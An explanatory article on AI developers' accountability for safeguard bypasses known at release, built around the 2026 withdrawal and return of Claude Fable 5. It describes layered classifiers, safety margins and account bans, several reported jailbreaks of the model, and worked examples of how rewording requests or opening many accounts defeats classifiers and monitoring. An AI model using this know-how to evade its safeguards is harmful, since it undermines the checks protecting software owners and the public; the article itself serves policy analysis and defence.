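# Accountability of AI developers for safeguard bypasses they know remain at release

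## What safeguards leave open when a model is released

Accountability for safeguard bypasses is what an AI developer owes others when it releases a powerful model knowing, or having good reason to believe, that some users will get past the measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers now put this knowledge in writing. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as the company's first model of that power open to general users. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called completely preventing the most serious kind of bypass "likely impossible". Within days a US government order led the company to withdraw the model, which returned on 1 July.

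Critics and defenders of a developer that releases a model with known safeguard bypasses read the same disclosures and reach opposite verdicts. There are four competing positions on what standard of care, or level of caution, regulators, courts and the public should expect of the developer. Some people argue that it may release the model if the remaining risk is low enough. Others want it to hold the model back until it has closed the bypasses it knows about. A third group wants someone outside the company to make that judgement. A fourth would let liability law set the standard, either through negligence, where the developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, or through strict liability, where it can be liable however careful it was.

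### The layers around a hosted model

The models at issue here run on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Customers send requests over the internet and never hold the model, so the developer can put safeguards around it. Developers can protect open-weight models much less this way, because anyone can download the files. Xander Davies pointed out in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that attackers who can alter a model's weights can remove any guardrails. His talk covered testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

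A request to a hosted model first meets access limits. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the general public got Fable 5, with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted partners that defend critical software got Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted. Access can also vary by account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

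Next comes the input classifier. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which works through how an imaginary developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough, has one running on every request, rejecting harmful ones at once and logging the incident. Fable 5's cyber classifier works in two stages. A small probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, on all traffic. Whatever looks suspicious goes on to a larger classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block. On most interfaces an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. (The probe needs the model to have begun reading, so the neat order of layers is partly a simplification.)

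Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, called a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, it made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch and accepted that this would annoy legitimate users. At launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average.

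A request that passes the input classifier reaches the model, which the developer has trained to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber bypass tests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal score measures only one layer, so the remaining 8.5 percent is not the failure rate of the finished product, which also has classifiers. This distinction has already caused a dispute. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a bypass achieved by prompting alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real bypass and stressed the strength of the classifier system.

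An output classifier then checks the answer and can catch harm that the wording of the request did not reveal. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of a model with these safeguards. It found that the classifiers reacted to risky keywords and, once enough pieces had appeared together, to the overall pattern of the work.

Two layers of safeguards act only after the model has answered, when some harmful answers may already have reached the user. The developer can review its logs and act against accounts. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar strength for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and the developer may report the user to law enforcement.

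None of these layers is reliable alone. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called all current techniques flawed but found that layering them can protect much better. Residual safeguard risk is the risk of harmful use that remains with all the layers in place, and it depends heavily on what the model could do without them. Anthropic gave its models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to develop working attacks. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4 percent of trials, and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 percent. On that task, the gap is roughly what an attacker would gain over Opus 4.8 by getting past Fable 5's safeguards entirely. Security researchers call such a gain uplift, meaning what a model adds to a wrongdoer's ability beyond the tools and information already available.

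### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass, which most of the literature calls a "jailbreak", is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts bypasses into three classes by what they unlock. A minor bypass unlocks only things within the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway, such as help finding a software flaw that other tools can already find. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour and little else. A universal bypass is a single method that lets the user pursue a wide range of harmful tasks as if there were no safeguards.

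The three-way scheme partly conflates how broad a bypass is with how dangerous it is. Anthropic rates narrow harmful bypasses as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. But a single answer can do great damage if, for example, it reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return lets raters raise a score when a specific output is serious enough on its own, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

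"Universal" also has no settled meaning. Anthropic's system card applies it to methods that unblock most or all cyber tasks at once. Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, applies it to any added text that draws prohibited answers across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Davies uses it only for methods that get a user through harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. The meaning of a statement that testers found no universal bypass therefore depends on which definition they used.

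### What testing can and cannot establish

Developers look for bypasses by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards and report what they find. The red team may consist of employees, contractors, government testers or members of the public competing for a reward. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and covers its abilities, tests, safeguards and known limits. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the research group FAR.AI, argues that a system card needs tests of the model both with and without its safeguards. A model that looks safe may be too weak to do harm, in which case its safeguards remain untested. A strong refusal record also means little to readers who don't know what harm the model could do if its safeguards failed.

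An unsuccessful search for bypasses proves much less than a successful attack, which shows that one exists. In the public contest of the Fable 5 bounties, red-teamers made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to something like 1,000 hours of effort, and found two bypasses specific to single tasks but no universal one. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, none of 2,000 submissions succeeded. If those 2,000 were independent draws from everything an attacker might try, the result would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 0.15 percent (by a standard statistical rule, about 3/*n* for zero successes in *n* trials). At that rate, a million similar attempts would yield about 1,500 successes.

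The supposition also favors the developer, because attackers do not choose at random from the methods that testers tried, and they learn from failure. Anthropic listed other limits of the contests: contestants could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, identity checks kept the private contest small, and the public one ran on Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards.

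OpenAI accounts for persistent attackers in one of its bypass tests, which a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks. If each attack had an independent chance *p* of working, the model would have a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of withstanding all of them. If *p* were one in a thousand, it would withstand a thousand attacks only about 37 percent of the time. One success may be enough, since an attacker can reuse a working method or share it.

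Bypasses also remain because classifiers and trained refusals learn the difference between harmful and harmless from examples, and Hayum notes that no model generalises perfectly from its examples to new cases. Better data makes the errors rarer and changes where they occur. Testing measures how much effort a bypass takes. Davies reported in December 2025 that UK AISI had broken the safeguards of every model it had tried, but that the time needed had risen from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

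### Four states of knowledge at release

A developer can know about a bypass in several senses. In the plainest, it knows of a specific working method and releases the model without closing it, although it could reproduce the method, see what it unlocks and decide whether to wait. Before Fable 5's launch, Trajectory Labs found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, running with Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox, and adapted it to the launch configuration in five days of work. Anthropic reported the finding in the system card and did not mention a repair.

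Testers may also have made only partial progress towards a bypass when a model is released. In a few hours, UK AISI's red team developed a bypass that got an Anthropic model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. In roughly two more days, the team extended it to longer automated work, where it sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row but did not reliably complete whole tasks. The team was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned that these were interim results from a compressed test and that the hours spent did not measure the safeguards' relative strength. Anthropic described the work as progress towards a universal bypass, though the single-question version might already count as one under Hayum's broader definition. A developer in this position has no finished method to defend against, but it knows who is developing the attack, what approach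 they are taking and roughly what a few more weeks of work could produce.

A general admission that some bypasses must exist is much weaker than an admission of a particular one, because it only describes a property of current machine learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor model of September, makes a general admission. It reports no evidence of a bypass of critical severity and adds that the company does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. Any company, careful or careless, could truthfully say that it does not expect perfect robustness. That statement does not identify anything for engineers to fix, and if it were a reason against release, it would apply to any capable model.

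Finally, the developer may be silent. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* surveyed the industry in early 2025 and found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1 model. On chemical, biological and nuclear risks, it found little more from Meta than a statement that the company had detected no meaningful uplift. An outsider cannot tell from silence whether a company never tested, tested and found nothing, or found something and withheld it. Any rule that punishes admissions has to account for this, because the easiest way for a developer to comply is to say nothing.

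The Fable 5 launch documents include a specific finding, a report of partial progress and a general admission. People who say Anthropic released the model knowing it could be bypassed may be referring to any of the three.

### Three senses of accountability

Holding a developer accountable can mean requiring it to publish what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead with the release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act imposes duties of this sort, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets them out, and Anthropic maintains a compliance framework to meet them. Accountability can also mean requiring the developer to repair the fault or withdraw the product. CNAS lists responses ranging from patching a single bypass to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Or it can mean requiring the developer to pay compensation or face a penalty. A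 company may meet one of these demands and fail another, for example by fully disclosing a weakness but not fixing it.

All three are easier to apply when a product injures its own user. If a kettle shocks its owner, the owner has the kettle, an expert can find the fault, and nobody else's decision comes between the fault and the injury. With a bypassed model, a third party chooses to do harm, and the victim may be a hospital or a bank that has never dealt with the developer.

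Explaining a weakness becomes harder because a full account would also instruct attackers. The developer therefore has a good reason to withhold the details outsiders would need to check its claims, but a developer with something to hide can give the same reason. Repair is harder because attackers change their approach after a fix, and each time the developer tightens a safeguard, it also affects innocent users. When Anthropic trained a new classifier against the bypass that had led to Fable 5's withdrawal, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

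Making developers pay for harm from an attack requires deciding who caused it. The attacker acted deliberately and might have succeeded with another tool. In tests of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four sessions, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well on their own. After a real attack of this kind, the victim would have to show which company's model had mattered. The best evidence would be in logs the victim does not have, and Anthropic deletes its own logs after 30 days in almost all cases.

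## The release, withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

All four positions are based on the same events over three weeks in June 2026. Much of the record comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, whose accounts conflict on several points that matter for judging accountability.

### Before the launch

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 companies under Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers discovered them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how access expanded and trust between Anthropic and US security agencies declined. The administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to The Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that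 officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, at least one agency wanted restrictions before anyone had reported a bypass of the public model. The company was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label it is challenging in court.

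A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the 9 June launch date several times and that officials had not objected. Anthropic says the US government took part in testing the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the president's 2 June executive order on frontier AI.

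### 9 to 11 June: the first reports of a bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and said that a method using several AI agents had drawn restricted material from the model on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic soon disputed the claim, telling SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information already in public sources. In its view, Pliny had got past only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers. The company added that a wider review of recent usage, based on logs that only it holds, had found no successful circumvention that produced dangerous content.

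The report that led to the model's withdrawal came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past its cyber safeguards and, according to Herrera and Nolan, promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including models from other developers.

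Other accounts differ. PBS dates Jassy's warning to Friday. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* Mythos model, cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, which would make Amazon's report less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic believed that the government had received one potential bypass. Six independent discoveries would suggest that the method was easy to find, but the companies may all have been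 calling about the same discovery.

The NSA's view of the finding is known only secondhand. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the agency to audit Amazon's results, and that the agency concluded a user could remove the guardrails. This could mean that the technique removed the safeguards generally, which would contradict everything Anthropic has published about the case. It could also mean only that a bypass existed, which Anthropic agreed was true, having said at launch that bypasses would occur.

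### 12 June: the order and the shutdown

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation. The deadline would have been 2:30 p.m. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

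The order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

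The order still allowed Americans to use both models. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m., three and a half days after launch. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

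The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unusual in two respects. The Commerce Department had never before applied export controls to a model as such, as distinct from the weights or source code behind it. It had also long advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or code is transferred, and three of its advisory opinions saying so were still on its website. The letter relied on a provision against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for that concern in the models' reported offensive abilities, but no precedent for extending it to every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

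### Asked to fix it, or told to remove it

The best-known official account came a day later in an X post by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and formerly the administration's AI czar. According to the post, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a bypass of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, rejected the company's description of the bypass as minor, and denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

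Anthropic disputes that it refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its statement that evening, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow bypass.

The two sides also disagree about how willing Anthropic was to engage. An official told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was absent because he was at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

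The two accounts may differ partly in emphasis. Both sides describe Amodei arguing on the phone that the bypass was narrow, and both agree that the model stayed available until the order arrived. An official who had asked for a fix and got a technical rebuttal might call that a refusal, while the company might call it asking for evidence. Anthropic's complaint about missing details also concerns only what the government told it, not everything it knew. Amazon had already sent the company its finding, and by the evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order.

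However, the accounts contradict each other about Anthropic's options. Sacks describes a choice between repair and withdrawal, while Anthropic's source describes only withdrawal. Even if officials did mention repair, 90 minutes was probably too short for it, because the eventual fix required Anthropic to train and test a new classifier.

The government may have had reasons besides the bypass. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House also acted on a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic replied that it blocks use of its products from inside China and that officials had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the bypass.

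### What Amazon's researchers had found

Anthropic's fullest account of the Amazon report appeared on 30 June. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker might use to break in. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how someone could exploit the flaw. (The company's statement of 12 June had mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, with no reference to an exploit.)

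To judge the uplift, Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. It reported that many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also tried the one exploit demonstration on at least eight models, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to a Mythos-level model and had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

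If the test is accurate, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the test itself and published no success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the weaker models succeeded every time or once in many tries. The test also covers only the flaws that Amazon used. A method that gets past a classifier on easy problems might also work on hard ones, where Fable 5 has a large advantage over other models. Checking this would require trying the method on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, and Anthropic described no such test.

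Anthropic's published rules make the exploit demonstration harder to classify. In a later post on what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop, the company lists fixing simple or known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. It puts exploit development in a higher-risk group that it expects to block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The single demonstration therefore seems to be the kind of work Anthropic wanted to stop, even if this instance was too easy to matter. Yet the company wrote on 30 June that all bypasses of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. That statement is also hard to reconcile with the Firefox exploit that Trajectory Labs obtained before launch, unless Anthropic was counting only reports received after launch.

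### Moussouris's review

Before the order arrived, Anthropic privately shared the paper with Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for handling reports of software flaws and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

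Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes the set-up in more detail than Anthropic's does. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The planted flaws affect how to interpret the result, because a model cannot have memorised them from public reports. Fable 5 declined to audit the code for security problems but helped repair it. The researchers then turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

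Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work and denied that it was a bypass. Defenders need a model that can fix a flaw, explain why the fix matters and write a test to confirm it works. She predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence.

The same output can help both defenders and attackers. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the process to find weaknesses in someone else's software. A test that triggers a flaw to check a repair can also show how to exploit unrepaired copies. If Anthropic and Moussouris were referring to the same code, this may explain why Anthropic described it as an exploit demonstration and Moussouris as scripts for testing patches.

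Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were advancing quickly. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had, so the number of signatories is weaker evidence about the report than it looks. The signatories could judge what security work requires and what other models can do, but not what Amazon had shown.

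Moussouris's review persuaded few people in the administration. An unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have contributed to the order. The source said it did not help that her analysis was endorsed by Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had dismissed as head of the US cybersecurity agency during his first term. Moussouris's technical claims do not depend on her politics, but the government and Anthropic had no reviewer whom both trusted.

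### The talks and the demand for unbreakable safeguards

By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington and Sacks was saying publicly that the problem should be easy to resolve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Herrera and Nolan report that by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement.

One obstacle was that officials, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that no developer knows how to build these, and Anthropic had said much the same at launch. If the government had held to the demand and applied it evenly, it would have kept every comparable model off the market. Sacks had publicly asked only for a repair of the one bypass. In a third version, from an Axios report that Willison quotes, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that,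 short of perfect resistance, an "attitude fix" on Anthropic's part might be enough.

An administration official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set and so did not pose the same threat. The official added that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. This reasoning concerns the underlying model's capabilities, so it does not answer Anthropic's point that weaker models could produce the same outputs. But an official worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards could treat even a trivial bypass as a warning that the safeguards might fail more seriously.

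The shutdown also affected users abroad. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous a future bypass was. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so for several days vetted customers could again use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the more heavily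 guarded public version stayed offline. The government evidently cared about who had access as well as how strong the safeguards were.

### The terms of return

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The bureau is the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. He also wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

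The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own test showed can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the report. The change therefore largely stopped Fable 5 from doing the task, but people could still get the same result, including some users of the same service. It made more sense as a way to keep people from probing the stronger model than as a way to keep them from finding these flaws.

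Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed, in the company's words, that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the department issued its order, so their verdict did not by itself decide whether the model could stay on the market. The order is compatible with that verdict, because a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

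The rest of the settlement consisted of promises. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* likewise describes an exchange of commitments for the end of the licence requirement. Anthropic published its own list:

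- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers on hand during testing.
- It will notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.
- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
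- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals, so not all of it was a concession. The published promises do not commit the company to releasing only models whose safeguards nobody can bypass. The company also opened a programme for researchers to report new bypasses and began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

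Moussouris welcomed the model's return but objected to the fix. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that her prediction had come true because the new classifier, as Anthropic admitted, flagged routine coding and debugging more often, and defenders do that work every day. Organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5 would suffer most, she wrote, while attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models. Anthropic's figure of 99 percent counts against her prediction that no meaningful fix was possible. The rise in false alarms supports the other part of her prediction, but Anthropic did not quantify it, so nobody outside the company can say how much defensive work the fix disrupted.

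### What was settled and what was not

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a fuller defence of the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model's dissemination. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments and cited CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was needed. His answers do not explain how the evaluation led to a ban on 12 June when, by Anthropic's account, CAISI rated the original safeguards highly.

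Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely within 18 days, and the government let the model return without the perfect safeguards that officials had reportedly demanded. Developers also learned that the government was prepared to stop the sale of a model already in public use. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June order. The episode did not settle whether the law gives the bureau those tools, because the controls ended through negotiation and the model's return did not depend on a court approving them.

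Anthropic and the government never publicly agreed on how serious the bypass was, or on whether Amodei had refused to repair it. They also set no threshold for the next case. A universal bypass would be more dangerous. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5 and that expert testers were still looking. In September it reported no evidence of critical-severity bypasses in Fable 5.1. That is a different claim, because severity on the company's scale depends on more than breadth. The model line has remained on general sale, most recently as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

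## The case for releasing a model with known limits

People who support releasing a model like Fable 5 accept that some users will get past its safeguards. They argue that every capable model has this weakness, so a regulator that required perfect resistance would in effect prohibit any release. They want developers to make bypasses slow, difficult and easy to detect, estimate the harm that bypasses could still cause, and weigh it against the model's benefits. Anthropic is the best-known advocate of this view and profits from it. But much of the method comes from government and independent researchers, and some of the most vocal supporters were security professionals who wanted to use the model.

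### Why supporters do not wait for a perfect safeguard

Better engineering can make classifiers and trained refusals err less often, but it cannot reveal what a user intends to do with an answer. Anthropic counts penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to break into its own systems, as "high-risk dual use" work. A hired tester who has the system owner's permission and a criminal who does not may send identical requests. The same problem arises in biology, where Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would have to block some honest users or let some dishonest ones through.

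Anthropic also compares bypasses to flaws in ordinary software, since no program is immune to them. It concedes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. The comparison is therefore good evidence that nobody can offer a perfect product, but weaker evidence that repairs will keep pace with attacks.

Withholding a model also achieves less if other models soon match it. Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she was right, withholding Fable 5 would have delayed the danger by months, which could still have helped a good deal, depending on how defenders used the time.

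### Slow, costly and detectable

At launch, Anthropic said it aimed to make any remaining bypasses slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. An example with invented figures shows why a developer might be satisfied with this. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three layers of safeguards, and each layer misses one in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If each failed attempt also has a one in ten chance of getting the account banned, then a ban is about a hundred times as likely as a success on any given attempt. An attacker who keeps trying therefore has roughly a 1 percent chance of succeeding before being banned.

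Doubling the chance of a ban would help about as much as halving the chance that an attempt succeeds. A developer can therefore reduce misuse by watching accounts more closely, even if the model becomes no harder to bypass. Attackers can partly offset this by opening new accounts. With ten accounts, the same attacker's chance of success rises to nearly 10 percent. The imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* therefore checks users' identities and has a separate red team measure how long it takes to get around the checks. It also watches the black market for bypasses and buys them when the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. It retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on whatever it has found.

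Anthropic has taken similar but less elaborate measures. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. When it announced the model's return, it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for bypass reports around the clock.

### The safety margin and its price

The safety margin is Anthropic's way of dealing with requests that a classifier cannot place with confidence. The company sorts cyber requests into four groups:

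- Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and exploit writing, are part of security professionals' daily work but closely resemble an attack.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, lean towards defence.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

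Anthropic wants to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups, and would prefer to allow much of the rest. But a classifier can only estimate how dangerous a request looks. Suppose it scores each request from 0 to 100 (these figures are invented). A plain request for an exploit scores 90, a programmer's request to check their own code for flaws scores 50, and a debugging question scores 10. With a threshold of 70, the classifier blocks the exploit request and allows the other two.

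An attacker then rewords the exploit request so that it scores 60, and it gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold from 70 to 40, the classifier blocks the reworded request as well. The attacker now has to lower the request's score by more than 50 points, where about 20 would have been enough before. But the classifier also blocks the programmer who wanted to check their own code, because that request falls in the safety margin between 40 and 70.

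The margin also means that an attacker who can lower a score by only a few points will mostly unlock requests near the threshold, which were probably harmless anyway. This is why Anthropic expects most bypasses to be minor. The reasoning assumes that disguises lower scores gradually. A method that completely confused the classifier might lower a request's score from 90 to 5 in one step, and no practical margin would stop it.

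Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 makes a block less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, along with a notice that a weaker model wrote it. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's estimate of fallbacks in under 5 percent of sessions includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the total disruption. That limit applies only to the average across all users. If security staff and biologists accounted for 3 percent of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of those sessions and the overall figure could still be under 5 percent. The open letter to Lutnick, as Kahn quotes it, said that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

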